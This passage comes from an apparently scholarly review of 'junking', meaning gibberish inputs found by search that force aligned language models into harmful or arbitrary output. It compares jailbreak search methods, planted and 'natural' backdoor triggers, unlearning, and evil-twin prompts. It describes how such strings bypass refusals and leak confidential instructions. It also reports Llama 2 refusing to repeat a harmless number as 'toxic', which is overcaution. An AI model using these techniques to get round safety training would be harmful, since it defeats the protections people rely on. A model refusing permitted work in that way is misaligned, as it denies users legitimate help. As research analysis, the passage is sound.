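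Automatic judges may be unreliable in this setting. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with human labels on 6,642 responses from attacked models. It measured how well one judge, JailJudge, separated harmful from harmless responses by Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. The errors mattered most for the Best-of-N attack, which generates many responses and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Junking also takes the best response from a long search, so it has the same weakness.

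These results do not transfer directly to the junking study. People labelled only responses that a first judge had already flagged as harmful, so the other judges were tested on unusually difficult cases and would probably do better on a full set that included plain refusals. Gemma 4 31B is also newer than the judges in the audit, and requiring two perfect scores is strict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each task instead of stopping at one. In a junking search, that could mean counting the distinct inputs that succeeded, or checking whether the final input did.

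The study at least avoids the cruder mistake of counting any output without a familiar refusal phrase as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that many studies do this, and that it substantially overestimates success compared with judging what a response means. A junking search that produced nonsense would count as a success under that rule.

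The success rates measure how often safety training failed, but they give little idea of how much the output would help an attacker. One Mistral response with a perfect score recommends making counterfeit banknotes with a 3D printer. The model failed to refuse, which is what the experiment was meant to detect, but the advice is useless.

### Whether single tokens matter

Rando and Vaiter also argue that the effect is spread over many tokens and that no single token is decisive. They tracked the loss after the best replacement at each step and found that it stayed close to the lowest value so far. They infer that changing one token does little to worsen the loss.

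The measurement cannot support that inference, because it records only the best of five sampled replacements. Suppose half of all possible replacements at some position would ruin the input. All five samples would be ruinous only once in 32 attempts, and the other 31 would be recorded as harmless changes. The curve can therefore look flat even if most single changes are destructive. It does show that tolerable replacements are easy to find, which helps explain why such a simple search makes progress. Measuring fragility would require recording the average or worst replacement, and experiments that alter finished strings give a more direct answer.

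### The natural backdoor hypothesis

Rando and Vaiter interpret their junk sequences as "natural backdoors". In computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a system. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2024; a different Rando) planted one in a language model by tampering with the human feedback used in safety training, so that a secret trigger would unlock harmful responses. The trigger worked for arbitrary requests, and an attacker who knew it did not need to run a search. Under Rando and Vaiter's interpretation, training can leave similar triggers behind even when nobody has planted them.

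Like planted triggers, junk sequences are odd strings that lead to harmful output, but they differ in most other respects. Each one comes from a separate search for one target text, and the study does not test whether it works for any other. No particular event in training is known to have produced it. The authors remark in passing that "natural backdoors are not backdoors", since nobody implanted them.

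The paper's evidence that training created the sequences is their low likelihood as inputs. It compares the perplexity of the junk sequences with that of 3,000 conversations between people and GPT-4. On all four models, the junk sequences had much higher perplexity than ordinary text of similar length, and the two distributions were clearly separate. Perplexity looked the same for sequences that earned full marks from the judge as for those that only reproduced the target text. According to the paper, the gap is larger than the one reported for gibberish suffixes. This is strong evidence that junk sequences can be detected, and filters that score an input's likelihood make use of the gap.

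The strings' high perplexity is much weaker evidence about their origins. The search fills its positions with tokens drawn uniformly at random, and strings made that way are unlikely as text whether or not they control anything. High perplexity is therefore equally likely whether or not training created special triggers, so it cannot favour either hypothesis.

The perplexity result counts against the explanation that the model had often seen these exact strings in pretraining and learned what should follow them, because memorised text usually has low perplexity. But the result also makes the paper's description of the sequences as rare configurations "learned" in training awkward. A 100-token string that never occurred in the training data can have an effect only because of how the model generalises from text that did.

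The word "backdoor" might then mean only that a junk sequence works because of the model's trained weights, which is true of every input to a trained model. It might also have a stronger sense, that some identifiable feature of the training made certain strings into triggers. Recurring tokens would be evidence for the stronger sense. Geiping and colleagues found that a small group of tokens, including brackets and fragments of the chat template, appeared repeatedly in their attack strings. Rando and Vaiter do not report a comparable count for theirs.

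The fact that a string works is little evidence that someone planted it, as a 2023 competition showed. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge fine-tuned models from the Pythia family to produce 100 target texts in response to secret triggers, ten for each target. They gave participants all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked for the other triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report that most teams could make the models produce the targets almost perfectly, and that even simple evolutionary searches without gradients were enough. The winning entry scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the targets but 0.167 for resemblance to the planted triggers, about what sentences sampled at random from text similar to the known triggers would have scored (0.14 to 0.17).

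The teams had found other strings that worked just as well. Maloyan and colleagues add that the planted triggers were often not local optima, so a search starting from one could improve on it by changing a few tokens. This fits Rando and Vaiter's claim that effective strings exist without anyone planting them. It fits less well with the idea that such strings are hidden ways into a model, since they were more plentiful and easier to find than the planted triggers.

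The competition is limited evidence about junking because fine-tuning had taught the models to write those exact targets, which probably made the targets easier to force, and because Pythia models have had no safety training. One team also noticed that a search went much faster if it started from a planted trigger for an unrelated target. The triggers that worked may therefore share some structure, perhaps because of the fine-tuning.

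Later work on planted backdoors treats the ambiguity as a practical problem. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, added a separate verification stage to their detector because other adversarial strings behave so much like real triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) conjectures that larger models will show a greater difference between forcing a target and recovering its planted trigger, because they have more ways to encode a trigger, but it does not test this.

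### Controls that would test the hypothesis

Several comparisons could distinguish the natural backdoor hypothesis from the simpler view that a search can find an input that makes a trained model produce almost any target text. The first would use harmless targets. If the same search could force the opening of a bread recipe just as easily, its success with harmful openings would be little evidence of hidden harmful triggers in particular. Cherepanova and Zou did find that gibberish produced harmful texts as easily as benign ones.

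Running the experiment on base models would test the role of safety training. If, for example, a base model needed 5,000 evaluations for a target and its aligned version needed 30,000, safety training would have made junking harder without preventing it. If the aligned version were easier to control, one could begin to argue that safety training had created some of the triggers. Rando and Vaiter attribute the triggers to pretraining and fine-tuning together, but they tested only finished models, so they cannot separate the two.

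A third control would be to try junking on a network that has learned nothing. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem suggests that, for some kinds of input, controllability comes from the architecture, whatever the weights encode. An untrained network would be an imperfect comparison, because it gives all tokens roughly equal probabilities and may be unable to make any text very likely. Shuffling a trained model's weights within each layer might be fairer, since it would preserve their sizes but destroy what they had learned. If junking worked on the trained model but failed on the shuffled one, training would clearly be responsible for the controllability, but that would not necessarily make it a backdoor.

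The perplexity analysis lacks a control set of random strings. This comparison would show whether successful junk sequences are more or less likely than the material the search draws on. Even a modest difference would be interesting, because the search does not select inputs for how likely or unlikely they are.

### Limits, replications and larger models

Rando and Vaiter call their study a proof of concept and state most of its practical limits. They tested only open models of one size, without external defences, and did not run established methods such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient on the same task. Their search needs the model's probabilities and feeds in token numbers directly. If someone pastes a junk sequence into a chatbot as text, the software may divide the characters into different tokens, so the model receives a different input. This is another reason to treat junking as a diagnostic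 rather than a realistic threat, as Rando and Vaiter do. They suggest that developers might include junk sequences in safety training, but they did not try it.

No replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller and less capable than current chatbots, so the success rates should not be read as estimates for those newer systems. Rando and Vaiter leave open whether junking becomes harder or easier as models grow.

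The closest evidence on larger models comes from related attacks. Geiping and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 behaved much like the 7-billion version when they forced it to output random numbers. They also tested whether gibberish could make a car dealer's chatbot agree to a customer's refund request against its instructions. Most of their strings for the small model reproduced at least 90 per cent of the target text on average, while the one string they print for the large model reproduced 41 per cent. A single string is weak evidence that larger models are harder to attack, particularly as the researchers may have put less effort into the larger model because it takes more compute.

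*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* shows that gradient-based searches can still find gibberish suffixes that work on GPT-OSS-20B, a newer and larger open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. These attacks succeeded more often with coding requests than with prompts from standard safety tests. They keep the request in the input, and junking remains untested on such a model.

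## Experiments comparing harmful and harmless target texts

Rando and Vaiter searched only for harmful openings, so their success rates cannot show whether harmful text is harder to force than ordinary text. Comparing the two would give evidence about how safety training works. If the training lowered the likelihood of harmful text after every input, a threat should be harder to force than a news headline. If it lowered that likelihood only after inputs that resemble harmful requests, the two might be about equally easy to force with gibberish. Cherepanova and Zou made this comparison in 2024, and a more direct test does not seem to have appeared since.

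### Toxic strings and ordinary sentences

Cherepanova and Zou collected 800 target texts, 200 from each of four sources. Three sources were harmless: news headlines, the first sentences of Wikipedia articles, and those of corporate emails. The fourth was a set of toxic strings from AdvBench, such as threats and insults. These strings are complete statements, whereas Rando and Vaiter's targets, from another part of AdvBench, are openings that promise help with a harmful task. The experiment therefore tests whether an input can make a model write a toxic sentence, not whether the model will then help someone do harm.

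They ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient on Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, each in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They counted a search as successful if the model's response contained the exact target text. They also tried a looser rule, using a separate model to score how similar the response and the target were in meaning. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the rates under the looser rule in brackets.

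| Model | Toxic strings | Wikipedia | News | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 55 (60) | 40 (51) | 29 (32) | 20 (27) |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 42 (44) | 30 (33) | 13 (14) | 13 (16) |
| Vicuna 7B | 81 (83) | 66 (80) | 40 (47) | 35 (40) |
| Vicuna 13B | 77 (80) | 71 (84) | 44 (54) | 35 (47) |

Under the strict rule, toxic strings were the easiest targets for all four models. On Llama 2 7B, their success rate was 15 percentage points higher than that of Wikipedia sentences (95 per cent confidence interval about 5 to 25). On Vicuna 13B, the difference was only six points, which could be due to chance. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that harmful text is no harder to force than harmless text and sometimes easier, and that alignment may not extend to inputs so unlike ordinary language.

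The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Under the looser rule, the toxic strings' lead over Wikipedia shrinks to nine points on Llama 2 7B, and on Vicuna 13B they trail by four. Wikipedia sentences often contain rare names, and a single wrong name prevents an exact match. In one failure printed in the paper, Vicuna began a sentence about a Russian album correctly but credited the album to a different band.

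Comparing the two model families gives a rough check on the role of safety training, because Meta tuned Llama 2 Chat extensively for safety while Vicuna's developers concentrated on helpfulness. If Meta's training had protected specifically against toxic text, toxic strings should have had a smaller lead over Wikipedia text in Llama 2 than in Vicuna. Under the strict rule, the lead was 15 points in both 7B models, and in the 13B models it was 12 points for Llama 2 and 6 for Vicuna. Llama 2 was harder to control than Vicuna, but by about the same amount for harmful and harmless text. The families also differ in other ways, including their base models, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

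### Length and predictability

The four sources differ in length as well as harmfulness, and length had a large effect on the success rate. For targets of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 71 per cent of the time on Llama 2 7B and 91 per cent on Vicuna 7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, those rates fell below 10 and 20 per cent. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that gibberish mainly influences the first few tokens of a response, since every later token also depends on the response so far. Lengthening the input from 20 to 30 tokens partly offset the effect of longer targets, raising the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 40 to 67 per cent for Wikipedia sentences and from 29 to 47 per cent for headlines.

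Toxic strings and Wikipedia sentences, the two easiest sources, were also more predictable text, with lower average perplexities than headlines and emails. Cherepanova and Zou also tried to force strings of random tokens, which are highly unpredictable, and succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time.

Four averages are weak evidence of a trend, and the researchers found no clear relationship between perplexity and success for individual targets. One possible reason is that perplexity reflects the average loss per token, whereas a search has to reduce the total loss. For example, a six-token email with an average loss of 5 has a total loss of 30, while a 20-token encyclopaedia sentence with an average loss of 3 has a total loss of 60. The email has the higher perplexity but may still be easier to elicit.

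Familiar text is easier to elicit, even from models without safety training. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for the shortest input that made Pythia models reproduce a given text exactly. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they found an input shorter than the text for 47 per cent of a set of famous quotations, but only 11 per cent of paraphrases of them. They never found one for random strings, or for sentences from news articles that appeared after the models' training.

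Predictability can therefore change the success rate by much more than the 15-point gap between toxic strings and Wikipedia sentences. Suppose toxic strings would have succeeded 70 per cent of the time on Llama 2's base model, because they are short or predictable, and safety training reduced this to 55 per cent. The published result would be the same. The experiment makes a strong barrier against toxic text unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

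The perplexities also provide some evidence about safety training. Cherepanova and Zou measured them with the aligned models, and toxic strings had one of the lowest, below that of the openings of corporate emails. If training had made toxic text very unlikely in general, its perplexity should have been high. Training may still have raised it, but the amount is unknown without the same figures for the base models.

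### The same sentences after a plain request

For all four sources, not only Wikipedia, Cherepanova and Zou also compared gibberish with a plain instruction to repeat the target sentence. Comparing two inputs for the same targets partly avoids the problem of predictability. The table gives the average loss per token. The paper labels it perplexity, although many of the values are below 1, the lowest possible perplexity.

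| Model | Input | Toxic strings | Wikipedia | News | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Gibberish | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Request | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.92 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | Gibberish | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | Request | 2.19 | 1.57 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| Vicuna 7B | Gibberish | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Vicuna 7B | Request | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
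| Vicuna 13B | Gibberish | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Vicuna 13B | Request | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

In both Llama 2 models, toxic strings were the least likely of the four kinds of text after a request and the most likely after gibberish. For the 7B model, a typical token of a toxic string had a probability of about 0.08 after the request and 0.62 after gibberish.

Predictability alone probably cannot explain this reversal. Even an unusual sentence is easy to copy when the request includes it, so toxic strings should lose most of the advantage of being predictable. That would make them about as likely as text from the other sources, not the least likely. Safety training is the most likely reason, since it trains Llama 2 to refuse requests to write a threat. The toxic strings showed no visible penalty after gibberish. Vicuna shows a weaker version of the same pattern, with toxic strings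 the most likely of the four sources after gibberish and the second least likely after a request.

This is the study's best evidence that safety training lowers the likelihood of harmful text mainly after recognisable requests. But it depends on a single wording of the request, and the paper does not make clear whether the gibberish averages include failed searches. If the averages exclude them, they exaggerate how well gibberish works, possibly more for some sources than for others.

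### Training a model to forget

Developers can also try to remove content from a model instead of training it to refuse. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B chat model to forget the Harry Potter books. Cherepanova and Zou then tried to make both the original model and the fine-tuned one produce 60 sentences about the books. The success rate was 66 per cent for the original model and 36 per cent for the fine-tuned one.

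The sentences had also become less likely in themselves. Their average perplexity rose from 3.19 to 4.28. If these figures are logarithms too, each token was about a third as likely as before, which makes a 12-token sentence about half a million times less likely.

A refusal depends on the request, and gibberish does not resemble the requests that the model has learned to decline. Training a model to forget content lowers the probability of that content, seemingly after many kinds of input. This would explain why forgetting made the search noticeably harder, while the main experiment found no evidence that safety training made toxic strings harder to produce. Forgetting was still only a partial defence, since the search succeeded for more than a third of the sentences.

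The test has two weaknesses. Cherepanova and Zou report no results for unrelated sentences on the fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuning may simply have made the model harder to control in general. Some of the target sentences are also false. One gives Hermione a white cat named Snowy, while in the books her cat is ginger and called Crookshanks. Forcing a model to write that sentence shows control over its output but does not show that the model remembers the books.

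Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the model's memory more directly. They searched for inputs that would make it give an affirmative answer to a question about the books, and the search used no information about the correct answer. The original model answered correctly 57 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned one 50 per cent. The fine-tuned model also gave true answers a higher likelihood than false ones, and it could still answer questions about the books in Russian. Fine-tuning the model to forget the books had apparently made certain English sentences less likely but left most of the knowledge in place.

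*Alpaca against Vicuna* (2024) likewise recovered text from the model that was supposed to have forgotten it. Responses to optimised prompts overlapped with the original passages by 23.6 per cent, compared with 10.2 per cent for responses to simpler prompts built from the passages.

### A harmless number that the model refused to repeat

Aligned models sometimes refuse to produce harmless text, which lets researchers separate refusal from harm. When Geiping and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat to repeat a random 19-digit number, it refused, calling the number a "harmful and toxic combination of digits". They had given the model a set of standing instructions that Meta later stopped recommending because they caused too many refusals of harmless requests. With the same instructions in place, gibberish made the model output the number with near certainty.

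The number was harmless, so the refusal must have come from how the model handled the request. Replacing the request with gibberish removed the refusal. This agrees with the Llama 2 results in the table above, although it concerns only one number and unusually cautious instructions.

The result need not conflict with the success rate of under 3 per cent for random strings. A digit has only ten possible values, so a 19-digit number contains about 63 bits of information, roughly as much as four tokens drawn at random from Llama 2's full vocabulary. Geiping and colleagues also used 256 input tokens, almost 13 times as many as Cherepanova and Zou.

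Longer targets needed longer inputs. With 20 input tokens, the output matched 61 per cent of a four-token target but only 16 per cent of an eight-token one. With 50 input tokens, the figures were 89 and 88 per cent. The researchers suspect that the input may have to grow faster than the target, but the searches were too noisy to establish the exact relationship.

Geiping and colleagues obtained many other kinds of behaviour from Llama 2 7B Chat:

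- **Profanity.** Inputs of 8 or 16 tokens made the model swear, which it normally declines to do. It sometimes objected to its own language in the next sentence.
- **False statements.** The model named a character from a television comedy as president of the United States and went on to invent further details.
- **Leaked instructions.** A single string could make the model repeat confidential instructions that the search had never used.
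- **Very long responses.** One string raised the average length of a response from 128 tokens to 6,019.
- **Forced endings.** Some strings made the model end its turn immediately, whatever conversation came before them.
- **Forced refusals.** Other strings made it refuse whatever the preceding text was about.

Most of these experiments are not examples of junking, because the gibberish accompanied readable text, such as a question or the developer's instructions. The researchers also usually measured success by how much of the target appeared in the output, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match. Still, the same kind of search could produce a refusal or prevent one, which would be surprising if these strings worked only by switching off the model's safety training.

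### Code and glitch tokens

Many of the strings contained fragments of computer code. Geiping and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn from web pages that mix code with ordinary prose. In a conversation, safety training makes certain responses unlikely, but a model completing a program may follow the program's logic instead. Some strings also contained unclosed brackets. The model would produce the target text, close the brackets and then return to its normal manner, as if the target were the end of the user's message.

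Another explanation involves glitch tokens, which rarely appeared in the model's training data. Developers build a vocabulary from strings that occur often in a sample of text. A string that is common in the sample but rare in the training data gets its own token, but the model has little data from which to learn what the token means. Rumbelow and Watkins described such tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2023 and found that they could cause bizarre responses. Geiping and colleagues noticed several glitch tokens among the most frequent tokens in their strings for Llama 2, including the Dutch word for media files. They recommend removing such tokens from the vocabulary.

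The researchers tested the first explanation by restricting which tokens the search could use to make the model reveal its instructions. The success rate was 73 per cent when they allowed all tokens made of standard keyboard characters. It fell to 60 per cent when they removed brackets and other tokens typical of code, and to 25 per cent when they allowed only English words. It was 80 per cent with only punctuation and other non-alphabetic tokens, although that set was about a sixteenth the size of the first.

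Code-like tokens seem to help, but the search often succeeded without them. Geiping and colleagues say they see no evidence that any of these mechanisms is necessary. The evidence for glitch tokens is weaker than for code-like tokens, because it is based on how often they appeared and not on a test without them. Neither mechanism depends on what the target text means, so if either is at work, it should apply to harmless targets as well as harmful ones.

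### Later comparisons

Later studies have tested both kinds of target, but not under matched conditions. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to write readable prompts that make another produce a given text. For toxic strings from AdvBench, the prompts succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. For ordinary web text, the researchers used the base model and reported average log-probabilities instead of a success rate, so the two results cannot be compared. They also quote a 57 per cent success rate for Greedy Coordinate Gradient on toxic strings in Llama 2, from Zou and colleagues' original study. This is close to Cherepanova and Zou's 55 per cent, which suggests that at least that figure is reliable.

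How well gibberish works on harmless tasks depends on what it has to achieve. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), gibberish was at least as good as readable but irrelevant text at raising or lowering how often models answered questions correctly, but it could not make them always choose option A. The paper concludes that steering a model towards such a specific output requires a coherent narrative. That conclusion is too general, because Cherepanova and Zou, and Geiping and colleagues, used gibberish to force exact sentences and numbers. However, they usually searched for an input that produced one target in one context, whereas always choosing option A means giving the same answer to many different questions.

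The wording of a target can also distort comparisons. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) measured the likelihood of an opening that began with "Sure, here's" after a harmless request for a blog post about programming. The likelihood varied considerably between models and was extremely low in several versions with extra safety training. According to the paper, their developers had probably used similar openings as examples of what the model should avoid. In such a model, starting with "Sure, here's" might make a harmless target as hard to force as a harmful one.

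A fair comparison would pair harmful and harmless targets that have the same form and length and are equally likely under the base model. Matching them under the aligned model would hide part of the effect, because safety training may already have made the harmful text less likely. No such experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. It would have to be fairly large, because the number of evaluations per successful search varies widely, with a standard deviation of around 30,000 in Rando and Vaiter's study. With that much variation and no benefit from pairing, a study would need about 140 targets of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of 10,000 evaluations.

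## Whether the strings are meaningless to the model

An input that controls a model cannot be meaningless to it in every sense, because it changes the model's output. "Meaningless" can mean that people cannot read a string, that the string gives the model no information it can use, or that the string is irrelevant to the task. A string can have one of these properties without the others. A Hungarian sentence is unreadable to most English speakers but informative to a model trained on many languages, and a clear description of a lighthouse is readable but irrelevant to an algebra question.

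Junk sequences are unreadable by definition. What junking shows about safety training depends on whether they are also uninformative to the model. If a junk sequence is a garbled request, the model failed to detect a request in an unusual form. Otherwise, the model wrote harmful text even though nothing in its input concerned the subject.

A string's ability to force a text does not show that the string is meaningful to the model. Under greedy decoding, any successful input identifies one text, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing it. A stricter test is whether a model can use the string for something other than producing the output it was optimized for, such as answering a new question.

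### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable prompts that have the same effect as readable ones. They compared two prompts by the responses each makes likely, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a readable prompt *x*\* and a candidate *x*, it is

$$d(x^*\,\|\,x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x^*)}\big[\log p(y\mid x^*)-\log p(y\mid x)\big]$$

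This is how much the log-probability of a response falls on average when *x* replaces *x*\*, over responses the model generates from *x*\*. It is zero only if every response has the same probability under both prompts.

The researchers sampled 100 responses to each readable prompt and searched for the string that made those responses most likely. They called this string the prompt's evil twin. The first term in the formula does not depend on *x*, so the search needs only the responses, not the readable prompt. Junking uses the same kind of search, but with one harmful opening instead of 100 ordinary responses.

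For comparison, they gave GPT-4 the same responses and asked it to guess the prompt. In tests with 100 instructions on Vicuna 7B, 92 per cent of searches that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original prompt than the guess was. For an instruction to describe how stars form, the divergence was 16.3 for the guess and 4.4 for the evil twin. A typical response to the original instruction was therefore about 12 million times less likely after the guess and about 80 times less likely after the twin. Over a 100-token response, a factor of 80 lowers the probability of each token by about 4 per cent.

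GPT-4's guesses were not always good paraphrases. One original prompt asked for two ways to aerate soil, but the guess left out the number and asked how to aerate soil in a garden. So the comparison shows that gibberish can match a prompt more closely than a loose paraphrase does, which is less surprising than it first sounds.

Many evil twins also look less meaningless on a second reading. The one for the soil prompt contains "aerate", "soil" and "ways", along with "két", which is Hungarian for "two". Another, for a question about problems that AI might cause, combines "problem", "use" and "AI" with words or fragments that mean "there are" in Spanish, "which" in Russian and "will" in Norwegian. Someone who knew enough languages could guess the request. Some of the English words are probably left over from GPT-4's readable guess, which the search started from. When the search started from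 arbitrary tokens instead, its results were closer than the guess in only 54 per cent of cases.

The twins also worked on models that weren't used in the search. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 3 for how well they answered the original prompt. Of 100 twins fitted to Vicuna 7B, 71 got the top rating on Vicuna itself, 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. This transfer is more likely if the twins contain ordinary words that any capable model can use than if each twin exploits a quirk of Vicuna's weights.

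The remaining tokens still seem to affect the output. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for unknown text, the output generally changed more for evil twins than for readable prompts. The search can do without the most exotic tokens, though. When the researchers excluded about 15,000 tokens that never appeared in a body of English text, the twins matched the originals about as well as before.

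### Which tokens do the work

Evil twins imitate a prompt over many responses, while a junk sequence has to produce one particular opening. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) studied ten-token strings that each produce one particular text, which is closer to junking. The texts were harmless, about eight tokens long, and generated by the model itself as continuations of Wikipedia passages. The main experiment used 208 strings for Pythia 6.9B, a base model.

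The researchers first deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the output stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73 per cent of the strings and removed about a fifth of all tokens. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 47 per cent of the deleted tokens but only 24 per cent of the rest. The search fixes the length of the string in advance, so it has to fill every position, even those that aren't useful.

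The last token could almost never be removed. It usually led naturally into the output, as "where" leads into a clause about what happened at a place. Most neighbouring pairs of tokens inside the strings never occurred in Pythia's training data, but pairs made of a string's last token and the output's first token were about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

Next, Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. On average, 303 replacements left the output unchanged, but the median was only 15, so a few very replaceable tokens, which the researchers call fillers, account for the high average. A filler has to be there, but hundreds of unrelated tokens would work in its place. Other tokens act as keywords and can be replaced by only a few others, often with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

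Some replacements changed the output in a way that made sense. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix", a statement about the largest city in Arizona became one about the largest city in Canada. This would be unlikely if the model treated each string as an indivisible code. But such clear cases were rare, as only about 3 per cent of replacements changed exactly one word of the output. In 59 per cent of these, the new output word was closer in meaning to the replacement than the old one had been, which is a modest tendency.

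The order of the tokens also mattered, so the strings were more than lists of keywords. Shuffling all the tokens except the last almost completely destroyed the output, with an average overlap of 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match. Some neighbouring tokens may work together as fragments of words or phrases. Gibberish strings are often fragile in this way. Cherepanova and Zou found that removing or replacing one token disabled more than 70 per cent of their successful strings.

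Ordinary text behaved similarly in several of these tests. The researchers could delete 61 per cent of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages, on average, without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the hardest to remove. They conclude that gibberish works through the same mechanisms as ordinary language. The results support this for base models, but chat models may differ. In OLMo 7B Instruct, the only instruction-tuned model they tested, 27 per cent of the strings could lose any tokens, compared with 60 per cent in its base version. The finding about the last token also may not apply to junking, because the chat template puts markers between the end of the user's message and the start of the response.

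### Words and statistics

Cherepanova and Zou checked whether their gibberish strings contained words from the target text. On average, about two of the 20 tokens in each string also appeared in the target, whereas a random 20-token string would share about 0.01 tokens with a 15-token target. But strings that shared more tokens with the target were not significantly more successful (the correlation was 0.06).

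Counting exact matches misses many related words. For example, the sentence in which Vicuna named the wrong band described a Russian group's second and final studio album. The gibberish for that sentence included "Russian" and "Studio", but also "finishing" and "zweiten", a German word for "second".

Other words in the gibberish indicated where the target text came from, though not its subject. Gibberish for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the sentences, and gibberish for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The model had probably seen such words near similar text in training, so they would make an encyclopaedic sentence or a headline more likely.

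The researchers also looked for structure in the order of the tokens, using conditional entropy. It measures how uncertain the next token *Y* remains once the current token *X* is known:

$$H(Y\mid X)=-\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share of neighbouring pairs in which *y* follows *x*. The reported values are 13.08 for gibberish, 13.35 for random strings and 12.06 for natural prompts. By this measure, gibberish was slightly more orderly than random strings, about a fifth of the way from random strings to natural prompts.

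These values are hard to reconcile with the formula. The study had about 800 strings of 20 tokens for this model. In a random sample of that size, most tokens occur only once or twice, so the current token nearly determines the next, and the formula would give less than one bit. The published figure for random strings is much closer to the entropy of the pairs, which would be about 13.4 bits if every pair in a 70 per cent sample of the strings were different. If the figures are entropies of pairs, some combinations do recur in gibberish, but possibly only because the search often chooses the same individual tokens.

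Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, examined which tokens such searches choose. They tested 17 open models and a small one that they trained on children's stories. The small model used whole words as tokens to make the strings easier to interpret. In the two models whose training data they could inspect, evil twins used rarer tokens than readable prompts did and spread their use more evenly across tokens. On a scale where 1 means that every token is equally common, the twins scored 0.93 and the readable prompts 0.80 for Pythia 1.4B. For the model trained on stories, the scores were 0.90 and 0.71.

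The 2025 study suggests that rare tokens may have stronger effects because the model has had little training on them. But most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, and the search is not biased toward common ones, so it would select many rare tokens even if their effects were no stronger. Comparing the strings it finds with random strings would help to separate these two explanations.

When the researchers deleted tokens one at a time, one token usually mattered far more than the others. In base models it was most often a punctuation mark, typically at the end, while in other models nouns were the largest group. In one twin from the model trained on stories, deleting the final exclamation mark caused a divergence of 14.0, compared with 2.6 for the next most influential token. Readable prompts showed the same pattern. It is unclear whether junk sequences do, because Rando and Vaiter did not delete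 tokens from finished sequences or analyse which words they contained.

### Strings that models can translate back

The best evidence that an unreadable string can carry usable information comes from *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They shuffled the words of a readable text and inserted exclamation marks at random. A gradient-based search then replaced tokens in the string to maximize the probability that a model would produce the original text when told to turn the string back into natural language. The search used Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B together so that the strings would not depend on the quirks of one model.

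The models could often translate the finished strings back, recovering the exact original for 56 per cent of short statements about invented companies and people and 66 per cent of simple mathematics problems. But the search had optimised the strings for this, so the researchers also asked the models ordinary questions about them. Because the companies and people were invented, the models could not answer from memory. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions about the shuffled text from which the search had started. The table gives the share of correct answers.

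| Model | Facts: natural | Facts: shuffled | Facts: fitted string | Maths: natural | Maths: shuffled | Maths: fitted string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (used in search) | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Vicuna 7B (used in search) | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
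| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o, which was not used in the search, answered 88 per cent of the factual questions correctly from the fitted strings, compared with 98 per cent from natural text and 61 per cent from shuffled text. The shuffled text contained all the original words, so the search must have added something that helped models work out the relations between the words. It may have restored some of the word order or removed misleading combinations. The fitted strings were much worse than natural text for the mathematics problems, which depended more on how the words fit together.

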